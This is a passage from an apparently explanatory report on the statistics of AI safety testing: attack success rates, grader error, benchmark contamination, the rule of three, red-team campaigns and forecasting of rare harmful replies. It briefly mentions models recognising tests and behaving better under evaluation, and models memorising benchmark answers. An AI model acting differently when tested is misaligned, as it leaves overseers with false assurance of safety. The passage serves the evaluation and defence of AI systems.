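| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
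| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

The first four harms pass the test, but by margins too small to mean much with 13 models. The large gaps at the bottom are more informative. Benchmarks rank models similarly on fraud, where what counts as a harmful answer is fairly clear. They agree far less on privacy, where one scorer may label any explanation of how surveillance cameras can reveal private information as harmful, and another only step-by-step instructions.

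Long-run effects such as emotional reliance and gradual persuasion resemble privacy harms more than fraud, because whether a reply is harmful depends on the user and on what came before. Khan and Hadfield-Menell did not test these effects, but their results are a reason to expect that two benchmarks of emotional reliance would disagree, and to ask for results from more than one.

### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

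Red-teamers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a grader counts as successful. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates can be compared only if they measure comparable things and do so accurately.

One study reported an 89 percent success rate for a new attack and 31 percent for an older one. For the new attack, the researchers collected 392 replies to each prompt and submitted the most promising one to the grader. For the older attack, they collected only one reply. Even if each reply had only a 1 percent chance of being harmful, there would be a 98 percent chance that at least one of 392 was harmful, so the comparison doesn't show whether the new attack is better.

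Chouldechova and colleagues also asked a model the same harmful questions repeatedly, without a special attack. Within 50 tries, they got at least one harmful reply for 83 percent of the questions. In another study, the best of 17 attacks had reached 88 percent on the same model, though with a different grader. A developer that reports an attack success rate therefore has to state how many tries the attacker had.

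Grader errors can also create a difference where none exists. Suppose two models each give a harmful reply to half of all attacks. For model A, the grader catches 76 percent of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 16 percent of the harmless ones, so the measured rate is 46 percent. For model B, it catches 90 percent and wrongly flags 30 percent, so the measured rate is 60 percent. Model B looks worse even though the grader is right 80 percent of the time for both models.

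Wan and colleagues found a similar problem with real models. They used the same attack on two versions of Meta's Llama, and their human annotator found success rates of 4.2 percent for Llama 2 and 5.0 percent for Llama 3, not a meaningful difference. With OpenAI's moderation tool as the grader, the rates were 3.5 and 7.7 percent, which made Llama 3 look worse. With another common grader, they were 4.4 and 1.9 percent, which made it look better, although that gap could have been chance. But when they compared two attacks of very different strength, all eight graders gave the same ranking.

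A developer that uses the same prompts and grader for its old and new models avoids some of these problems. But if the new model writes longer or more hesitant replies, the grader's error rate may change. The developer can check this by having people grade a sample of replies from each model. These problems don't affect red-teaming that only looks for failures, since one harmful reply is enough to show that the model can produce them.

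### A model's best and its consistent performance

Most benchmark scores are averages over questions that the model answers once or a few times each. A model can score very well on average while its answers to any particular question remain unreliable.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. With four tries at each variant, or 16 per group, all five gave at least one right answer in every group. They got all 16 right in an average of 85.8 percent of the groups.

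Small differences between models on a single try became large when every answer had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra to 29.4 points behind.

The benchmark measures accuracy rather than harm, and its questions are not typical, because its makers kept only those that some model had got wrong. People's individual answers to the original questions in the final set were right 91 percent of the time. The method would still be useful for safety tests, because a test that asks each question once gives the same score to a model that gives harmful replies to the same 2 percent of prompts every time and to one that has a 2 percent chance of giving a harmful reply to any prompt. With the first model, testers can find those prompts and developers can work on them. With the second, a user who asks 16 times has a 28 percent chance of getting at least one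 harmful reply.

### How test questions get into training data

Even a well-designed benchmark loses its value if the model's training data contains the test items or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) note in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* that training sets have grown by a factor of thousands since 2020. A developer that collects more of the internet is likely to collect more published tests too.

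*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes four ways a model's training data can come to overlap with a test. A developer may copy a website that hosts the test's files, collect blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, or train the model on exercises that resemble the test. Somebody may also add the questions deliberately to get a better score.

Leaked test items can raise a model's score. If a share *c* of the test has leaked, and the model does well on a proportion *q* of the leaked items and *p* of the others, its score is (1 − *c*)*p* + *cq*. Suppose a developer requires safe replies to 90 percent of 1,000 prompts. The model replies safely to 88 percent of the prompts it has never seen, but 250 of the prompts were in its training data along with good answers, and it replies safely to all of those. Its score is 0.75 × 88 + 0.25 × 100, or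 91 percent, so it passes.

A developer that knew which 250 prompts had leaked could remove them and get the true figure of 88, but only if the leak had not also improved results on the remaining prompts. Spiesberger and colleagues found that contamination can have this wider effect. They trained a model on copies or reworded versions of half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, and its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. It did not improve on a related test, although that test was so hard for the model that a small gain would have been difficult to detect. The model had apparently learned to answer MuSR questions rather than to reason better.

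In the safety example, this would mean the model had learned to handle prompts written in the benchmark's style. It might then respond safely to 94 percent of the 750 prompts that did not leak but to only 88 percent of what real users ask, so removing the leaked prompts would not reveal the problem.

Contamination of a test for dangerous abilities makes a model look more dangerous than it is, so the developer may be too careful. When the test measures safe behaviour, contamination makes the model look safer than it is, and the developer may release a model it should have kept back. A model familiar with published tests may also recognise more easily when it is being tested.

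### What each protection misses

Developers' main protection is the overlap check, a program that searches for text shared by the test and the training data. OpenAI searched for 13 matching words in a row for GPT-3 and 50 matching characters for GPT-4. Such checks catch copied questions but not reworded ones. For example, a search for "write a fake news story about a vaccine" would not find "draft a phoney press report on a new jab". *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that fragments of solutions, discussions and text written by other models may remain after a developer deletes the original questions.

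Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much the checks miss. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every question in MBPP, a test of basic programming, and for 76 percent of the questions in a set from Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers. No single check they tried removed more than about 6.5 percent of these reworded items. They also found at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, copied word for word into one of Olmo 3's training sets, an error its developers have since fixed.

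Reworded items were rare in the training data overall, at about four in 10,000. But when Spiesberger and colleagues added reworded MuSR questions at that rate, scores on other MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. The size of the effect varied between benchmarks, so subtracting ten points from every published score would not correct for it.

Another protection is a marker string, often called a canary, a unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's makers put in every file. Developers can search for the string and leave any document that contains it out of the training data. Testers can also ask a model to complete the string, and if it can, it was almost certainly trained on the files. This works only if developers search for the string and everyone who copies the questions copies it too. Somebody who discusses a question on a forum will probably leave the string out.

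Testers can also keep their prompts private. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 prompts and kept the other 432 secret. Secrecy prevents ordinary copying, but outsiders then can't check whether the hidden prompts are harmful or the answer key is correct. This is a serious loss because published benchmarks often have such faults. The prompts may also leak when a tester sends them to a company's servers to test its model. Even if nobody trains on them, a developer that runs the same private test on every version and keeps the highest scorer will slowly fit its models to that test.

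Finally, testers can use questions written after the model's training ended. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark from 2024, records when each of its problems first appeared. It reports that some models did much worse on problems published after the models' release than on earlier ones, which suggests that they had seen the earlier ones. But a new question may closely resemble an old one, and developers often keep training a model after the stated cutoff date for its data. If the model can search the web during the test, it may find the answer there. New questions may also be harder or easier than old ones, which makes scores from different years difficult to compare. Programming competitions produce dated problems every week, but nobody regularly publishes new conversations with lonely teenagers for use as a test.

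### The case of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known tests of AI programming, contained 500 problems from public software projects. A model had to fix each one, and hidden checks tested whether the fix worked. OpenAI used such tests in its Preparedness Framework to track the growth of models' abilities.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company came to abandon the benchmark. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible because their checks required details missing from the task. In one case, the model's written reasoning referred to the software's release notes, which contained the missing detail.

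OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some tasks. Gemini did this for one problem when given only its ID number. The problems came from public projects that many developers train on, so this could happen without anyone cheating.

The benchmark also had faults that lowered scores. OpenAI examined 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed and found that 59 percent had serious faults in their checks or descriptions. Some checks rejected correct solutions for using a different function name. Because contamination raised scores at the same time, nobody could work out a model's real ability from the total.

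OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30 percent of that benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. By then, the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks were broken, a model that solved every sound one would score only 70 percent, so the best models must have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks. This was possible because some checks accepted incomplete solutions.

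Programming should be one of the easier things to test, because a program either works or doesn't. If experts needed several rounds of review to find the faults in programming tests, tests of manipulation or emotional reliance probably contain faults that nobody has found yet.

### Datasets too large to document

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues foresaw part of this problem in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They argued that developers were collecting text faster than anyone could record what it contained, where it came from and whose views it represented. They called the result "documentation debt", meaning that the datasets were undocumented and too large to document afterwards. They recommended that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much text as they could document.

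Developers did not follow this advice. They got much more capable models by collecting more data, so few would now accept the limit that Bender and colleagues proposed. Software has also made it easier to examine a dataset after it has been collected. Spiesberger and colleagues processed 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training data in about two days with eight specialised chips. That included only 1 percent of its pre-training text, but a large company has thousands of such chips. Size is therefore less of an obstacle to finding test questions in training data than it was in 2021. It is still a serious obstacle to learning things like why somebody collected a text and whether the people in it had agreed, which Bender and colleagues also wanted to know.

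Secrecy is now at least as great an obstacle. Spiesberger and colleagues could do their study because Olmo 3's developers publish their training data, which the leading companies do not. Disclosure rules help only a little. The EU's AI Act requires companies to summarize their training data, naming the large public datasets they used and the main websites they copied, and stating whether they used customers' data or AI-written text. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models on the market before August 2025. Since January 2026, California has also required developers to post a summary of their datasets, including where the data came from and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work.

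An evaluator might learn from such a summary that a company had copied a site where programmers share their work. The summary would not show whether the copy included a particular test, and neither law requires a company to check.

Documentation is also getting harder because models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote. Developers collect websites where people have published chatbots' answers, and they also deliberately train new models on older models' outputs. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) explains that people quickly copy new benchmarks into forums and other datasets, and that even a test with restricted access may reach a model through another model's outputs. If an older model has learned a test's questions and writes practice exercises for a newer one, the newer model may learn those questions too, even though no file in its training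 data contains the test.

A grading model and the model it grades may also have learned from the same chatbot's answers, and so share that chatbot's flaws. If both have learned to praise every plan a user proposes, the grader is unlikely to give the other model a lower score for doing so.

Training on chatbot text may cause subtler harms. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' outputs first lose the rarer parts of the original data. Later research found that developers can largely avoid this by adding model outputs to the human text instead of replacing it. A benchmark of common questions might not detect such a loss, because the model would still answer them well.

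### What evidence larger training sets require

A developer that uses a benchmark score to decide on a release should publish an overlap report with it. The report would state how many of the test's items appeared in the training data word for word, how many appeared paraphrased, and how the developer searched for them. It would also give separate scores for these leaked items and the rest. Because leaked items can raise scores on the rest, the developer should also test the model on new prompts about the same harm, written by people who have not seen the benchmark. A much lower score on these prompts would suggest the model had learned the benchmark's style, unless the new prompts were harder.

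Developers would also need better records of where each part of their training data came from. For each dataset, they could record the source, the date of collection, any filtering, and which model wrote any synthetic text. These records are easy to make when a company acquires the data but very difficult to reconstruct later. A tester who discovered a leaked benchmark in one dataset could use them to find every model trained on that dataset.

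The most important safety tests should include fresh or secret prompts held by someone other than the developer. The holder could publish the definition of the harm, the grader's full instructions and a sample of the prompts so that others can judge whether the test is valid, then release the remaining prompts when it retires the test. This takes more work than reusing a public benchmark, because experts have to keep writing new prompts, so it makes most sense for harms where a wrong decision would be hard to undo.

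Companies have commercial and legal reasons not to publish their training data, but they could let outsiders search it. METR staff already work inside Anthropic, and outside assessors already work inside OpenAI. If their agreements allowed it, they could use the company's own computers to search the training data for items from a secret test, and publish only the number of matches.

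## What a clean test proves about rare harm among a billion users

Even a valid benchmark with fresh prompts covers a tiny share of the conversations a popular chatbot will have after release. If a model gives no harmful replies in 10,000 test conversations, its developer still has to work out what that implies for a billion real ones.

### How fast chatbot use has grown

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It had 100 million weekly users a year later and 200 million by August 2024 (문, *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*, 2026). It had 500 million at the end of March 2025 and 800 million that October (Dataconomy, *ChatGPT reaches 800M weekly active users*, 2025). Weekly users reached 900 million in late February 2026 (CTV News, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*) and 1.2 billion in September (ПРАЙМ, *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек*,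 2026). In early December, OpenAI reported more than 1.2 billion, over 100 million of them paying (DoNews, *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*).

Six months after signing up, people send about 50 percent more messages a day and use ChatGPT for almost twice as many kinds of work, according to OpenAI figures in TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026). So the number of messages has probably grown faster than the number of users.

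The weekly figures may overstate the number of people because someone could be counted twice, for instance if she had two accounts or used two devices without logging in. OpenAI's own researchers acknowledged this in a 2025 study cited in Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026). But an outside estimate is similar. The research firm Sensor Tower reported in June 2026 that ChatGPT's app had reached a billion monthly users, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

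### Why more use calls for more evidence

If a model gives dangerous advice once in ten million conversations, 100 million conversations will produce about ten cases and 1.2 billion will produce about 120. To keep the number at ten, the developer would have to cut the failure rate by a factor of 12 and run about 12 times as many tests to show that it had succeeded.

More users also get more benefit, though, and the risk in each conversation stays the same. So if one bad answer in ten million is acceptable for a million users, it is reasonable to accept the same rate for a billion when the harm falls on people who chose to use the chatbot. This argument is much less convincing for misuse, because one person who gets help with a weapon can kill many people who never used the chatbot.

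Even for harms to users, a popular model justifies more testing. A test costs the same however many people will use the model, but a flaw it reveals would have harmed a thousand times as many people if the model had a billion users instead of a million.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of conversations, and a tester checks *n* conversations chosen independently. The probability that none of them contains a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

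After a clean result, meaning no failures in *n* trials, the tester wants to know the highest failure rate *p* that could plausibly have produced it. Statisticians usually count a rate as plausible if it would give such a result at least 5 percent of the time, so the highest plausible rate satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*.

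Under the rule of three, a tester who runs *n* tests and finds no failures can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the rule to a 1983 medical article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, titled "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" The 95 percent means that if the rate were higher, at least 95 percent of such sets of *n* tests would have found a failure. The probability that the rate is below 3/*n* may not be 95 percent, because it also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

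After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, which still allows 300,000 failures in a billion conversations. The exact formula gives nearly the same number, about 299,500.

| Clean tests | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
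| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true number of failures could be zero. But 10,000 clean tests cannot distinguish a model that never fails from one that will fail 100,000 times in a billion conversations, because the second model would also pass all 10,000 about 37 percent of the time.

Kaur recommends that developers publish the upper limit on the failure rate instead of just reporting that they saw no harmful outputs. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model handled all of them safely, its developer could say that the model fails on fewer than about 1 in 174 requests of that kind.

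### When 10,000 tests count for fewer

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, and benchmark prompts often aren't. Their makers may write 25 versions of one request, and a model that handles the first version safely will probably handle the others safely too. To correct for this, statisticians divide the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 10,000 tests then count as roughly 2,900 independent ones, and a clean result is consistent with up to about a million failures in a billion conversations.

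Developers don't always publish enough to make this correction. For Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and reported that the model gave a reply more harmful than a standard refusal for four of the prompts. Users receive individual replies, but as Kaur points out, the published figures don't show how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one harm measure reported with exact numbers of both failures and tests.

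The 3/*n* limit also holds only if the grader catches every failure. If it catches only a share *s*, the limit rises to about 3/(*sn*). OpenAI's moderation tool caught 13 of 48 harmful replies in the comparison by Wan and colleagues. At that detection rate, the limit after 10,000 apparently clean tests would be about 1.1 million failures in a billion conversations.

Finally, the limit applies only to conversations like those in the test. Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real questions people had asked chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. This is partly by design, since their prompts imitate attacks and most users aren't attacking anything. But a model's clean record on blunt requests for bomb instructions still sets no limit on how often it fails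 a teenager who only hints that he is in trouble.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the share of ChatGPT users who showed signs of each of three kinds of distress or dependence in a given week. OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly users that month, so these shares can be converted into numbers of people.

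| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | People, out of 1.2 billion at the same share | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 0.03% |

The figure for suicidal users includes only explicit signs, while the figure for messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The numbers of people can't be added together because some users show more than one sign. The column for 1.2 billion users also uses the 2025 shares, which may have changed.

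The estimates could be wrong by a large factor even if OpenAI's detection system is very accurate. If the system wrongly flagged one in 1,000 healthy users for psychosis or mania, that would be about 800,000 people, more than OpenAI's estimate of 560,000. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and warns that its estimates may change materially.

The figures show that even a tiny share of conversations can involve more than a million people a week. This doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed anyone, because any group of 800 million people includes many who are suicidal or psychotic, and some of them will mention it to a chatbot.

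Testers should seek out conversations that show signs of suicidal thoughts or planning, because a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain only about five with signs of suicidal thoughts. If the model handled all five well, the tester could conclude only that it fails on less than about 45 percent of such messages. (This uses the exact formula because the rule of three is too rough for so few tests.) If the tester instead collected 10,000 independent conversations in which users showed signs of suicidal planning, and the model handled them all well, the tester could conclude that it fails in at most 3 in 10,000 such conversations. With 1.2 million of these conversations a week, there could still be up to 360 failures each week.

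OpenAI tested the updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its automated grader judged that the model met the company's standards 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent for the previous version. OpenAI deliberately chose conversations likely to produce bad replies, so it would be wrong to multiply the remaining 9 percent by 1.2 million people.

Clinicians who rated the model's replies on mental health agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time about whether a reply was desirable, so whether a test of 10,000 replies counts as clean will depend heavily on who rates them.

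### How far a clean result should change a developer's mind

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but a developer also needs to know how much a clean result should raise its confidence that the model is acceptable. Kaur calculates this by comparing the hypothesis that the model is unsafe and fails at a rate *p* with the hypothesis that it is acceptable and fails at a lower rate *rp*, where *r* is between 0 and 1. When *r* is 0.5, for example, an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one.

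The probability of *n* clean tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ for the unsafe model and (1 − *rp*)ⁿ for the acceptable one. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio. To update its view after a clean result, the developer multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio. It chooses in advance a threshold, *τ*, that the ratio must not exceed. If *τ* is 0.1, a clean result has to cut the odds to a tenth or less. For small *p*, the number of tests this takes is approximately:

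*n* ≥ −ln *τ* / (*p*(1 − *r*))

With *τ* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.5, −ln *τ* is 2.303. If an unsafe model fails once in 100 tests, the developer needs 2.303 / (0.01 × 0.5), or 461 clean tests. If it fails once in 100,000, the developer needs 2.303 / (0.00001 × 0.5), or about 460,500. The exact formula, *n* ≥ ln *τ* / ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)], gives slightly smaller numbers, which match Kaur's:

| Effect of a clean result on the odds that the model is unsafe | Tests needed if an unsafe model fails 1 time in 100 | Tests needed if it fails 1 time in 100,000 |
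|---|---|---|
| Cuts them to a half | 138 | 138,629 |
| Cuts them to a tenth | 458 | 460,514 |
| Cuts them to a hundredth | 915 | 921,028 |

The rule of three is a special case of this formula. If an acceptable model never fails, *r* is 0, and with *τ* = 0.05 the developer needs about 3/*p* tests. When *r* is 0.5, the developer needs twice as many, because a model that fails half as often as an unacceptable one is harder to distinguish from it than a model that never fails.

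Suppose a developer thinks its model has a 50 percent chance of being unsafe, and the model then passes all 10,000 tests. If an unsafe model would fail once in 100 tests, the developer can be practically certain that its model is acceptable. If an unsafe model would fail only once in 100,000 tests, the probability that the model is unsafe falls only to about 47.5 percent.

The threshold should depend on what is at stake. Kaur sets *τ* at 1/(*LO*), where *L* is how many times worse releasing an unsafe model would be than delaying an acceptable one, and *O* is the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. If a bad release would be 100 times worse than a delay and the odds are even, *τ* is 0.01. If other evidence has already reduced the odds to 1 to 9, *τ* is 0.09 and the developer needs only about half as many tests. Other evidence can therefore replace some of the testing, but the developer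 has to state how much it relies on that evidence.

Kaur assumes a developer can feasibly run at most 100,000 independent tests. At that limit, with *r* still at 0.5, a clean result cuts the odds of danger by less than half if an unsafe model fails less than about once in 72,000 tests. The limit seems low, since DeepMind's program wrote 500,000 questions for its chatbot in 2022. But raising it would help less than it seems to, because a program's questions tend to resemble each other and so aren't fully independent tests. Even ten million independent tests would only move the threshold to about one failure in 7 million.

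A single failure can be evidence that a model is acceptable if unsafe models fail often enough. An unsafe model that fails once in 100 tests should fail about five times on AdvBench's 520 prompts, so one failure is fewer than expected. But if an unsafe model fails only once in 100,000 tests, one failure in 520 roughly doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, while a clean result barely changes them.

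Showing that a new model fails less often than its predecessor takes even more tests. A developer needs about 3,700 independent prompts for each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is about 23 percent.

### What a red-team campaign is worth

To weigh the evidence from a red-team campaign, a developer needs to estimate the probability *q*₁ that the campaign gets a harmful reply from an unsafe model and the probability *q*₀ that it gets one from an acceptable model. The developer should then multiply the odds that its model is unsafe by *q*₁/*q*₀ if the campaign gets a harmful reply, or by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀) if it doesn't.

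The rates in this table are illustrative, and the first three rows use Kaur's.

| Success against an unsafe model | Success against an acceptable model | Odds of danger if the campaign finds nothing | Odds of danger if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | Divide by 9 | Multiply by 9 |
| 90% | 85% | Divide by 1.5 | Multiply by 1.06 |
| 90% | 90% | No change | No change |
| 50% | 5% | Divide by 1.9 | Multiply by 10 |

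If a campaign breaks 90 percent of safe models and 90 percent of unsafe ones, its result cannot help a developer tell them apart. The campaign in the last row succeeds much less often than the one in the second row, but its result is more informative whether it succeeds or fails. An attack success rate is at most one of the two numbers a developer needs, so a high rate does not show that a campaign is a good test.

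A campaign that separates safe from unsafe models can replace a lot of ordinary testing. If an unsafe model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one fails on one in 2,000, a developer would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to learn as much as from one unsuccessful campaign of the kind in the first row.

However, the developer has to count each whole campaign as one trial, even if the tester sends 100 messages, each shaped by the reply to the last. A second trial requires a different tester to start over without knowing anything about the first attempt. AI agents can now run many separate campaigns cheaply, but agents that use the same model are likely to overlook the same weaknesses, so a hundred of their campaigns may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

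To measure *q*₁, developers can run the campaign on a model they know to be unsafe, such as one without safety training. Kaur notes that developers often build such models but almost never report how often their campaigns succeed against them. This method can also overestimate *q*₁, because testers who always break a model without safety training may still miss a subtler flaw in a well-trained one, or be misled by a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. Measuring *q*₀ is harder still, because developers need a model they already know is acceptable.

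### Forecasting from the most failure-prone queries

A tester who records only whether each reply was harmful loses information about how likely a harmful reply was. A model might refuse two requests, even though it would comply with one of them once in 100 tries and with the other once in a billion.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such near misses to predict failures before they happen. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a reply to it shows a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for a dangerous chemical. A tester can estimate this probability by sampling many replies to the same query. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and the highest is likely to rise as people send more queries.

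To make a forecast, the researchers convert each test query's elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. They plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, then fit a straight line through the points. To predict the worst of 100,000 queries, they extend the line to a share of 1 in 100,000, read off the score and convert it back into a probability.

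For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability goes from −6 to −4, so its magnitude shrinks by a third. If the points lie on a straight line, it will shrink by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries would then succeed about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A developer that had seen no failures in 1,000 tests would have good reason to expect some after release.

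The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern that gives a straight line, and justify this partly by analogy with how models improve during training.

Researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. The researchers made forecasts from small samples of these queries and compared them with the worst query in much larger samples. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability.

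Across all the sample sizes and models tested, 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the correct value. The average error was about 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of 50, so the remaining 28 percent must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries did worse, and underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the straight line. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they might lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

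Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would write one particular sentence containing a key fact. This takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, forecasts of when the worst query would succeed in more than half of tries were right 75 percent of the time.

The method depends on people sending the same kinds of queries after release as in the test. Developers can come closer to this by testing on earlier users' conversations, but attackers will change their approach when they meet a new model. The forecasts also depend on just ten queries, so a different sample could give a different line. The researchers checked forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the number of queries they had tested. They expect the line to continue to billions of queries, but the effect of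 a small error in its slope can grow with every further tenfold increase. The method is therefore better for warning of a failure than for certifying that none will occur.

### Estimating the chance of a rare reply

Jones and colleagues relied on one fixed sentence because estimating the chance of a rare reply directly takes so many samples. If a model answers a query harmfully once in 10,000 tries, a tester who samples 500 replies will see no harmful reply 95 percent of the time.

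In April 2026, Angell, Singhal and colleagues published *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, which uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model writes harmful replies with less computation. They make an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activity as it writes, in a direction that makes harmful replies more likely. They then sample replies from this version and weight each one by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. To estimate the original model's rate of harmful replies, they add up the weights of the harmful replies and divide by the total number of replies sampled.

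Suppose that 250 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and that the original model would be 5,000 times less likely to write each of those 250. The original model's estimated rate of harmful replies is then 250/500 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000, and the tester can calculate this without waiting for the original model to produce a harmful reply.

The researchers tried this on five fairly small open models, using 313 harmful requests. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The ordinary samples also showed that checking a single reply per request can miss many requests that sometimes get a harmful one. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, 1.6 percent of the requests got a harmful reply when the model gave only its most likely reply to each, but 74 percent got at least one when it gave 10,000 replies to each.

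Harmless-looking changes of wording greatly affected the estimated chance of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama's estimated chance of a harmful reply went from about one in 8 million to 28 percent. A developer that has carefully measured the risk for one wording may therefore know very little about the risk for another.

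Estimates for many wordings are more useful. The researchers used 30 percent of the reworded requests to predict the worst failures among the other 70 percent, and the predictions were close. But all the rewordings came from the same 309 requests, so this was much easier than predicting what strangers will ask.

This method requires access to a model's weights, so outside testers would need a company's help to apply it to ChatGPT or Claude. The researchers also left out models that reason before answering, which now include the leading ones. The method still fills a gap in the earlier work, because a tester can use its estimates in a forecast like that of Jones and colleagues instead of relying on a single sentence.

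### Harm that no single reply contains

The rule of three, likelihood ratios and tail forecasts all depend on a grader that can recognise harm in a single reply, so more samples do not help them detect cumulative harm. A billion clean essay outlines would put an upper bound of 3 in a billion on the rate of harmful outlines, even if the students who relied on them lost the ability to plan an essay. Forecasting from near misses would not help either, because the model is not close to writing a harmful outline.

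Angell and colleagues suggest extending their method to longer conversations, in which a program plays the user and a grader judges the whole exchange. This could show whether a chatbot gradually comes to agree with a user's delusion, but not whether a student has lost a skill.

The rule of three could still apply if researchers counted people instead of replies. If they followed 300 students using a chatbot for two years and none became worse at planning essays, they could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 percent of similar students would. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, they would need 30,000 students. But some students would get worse at planning even without a chatbot, so a clean result is unlikely, and the researchers would need a comparison group instead.

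## Whether behaviour after release can be forecast from earlier conversations

Most test prompts are not much like what people ask a chatbot. Companies with an established chatbot have a better source of test prompts in their records of what people asked the previous model. In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI published a study of how well such records forecast a new model's behaviour.

### The evaluation gap and its medical example

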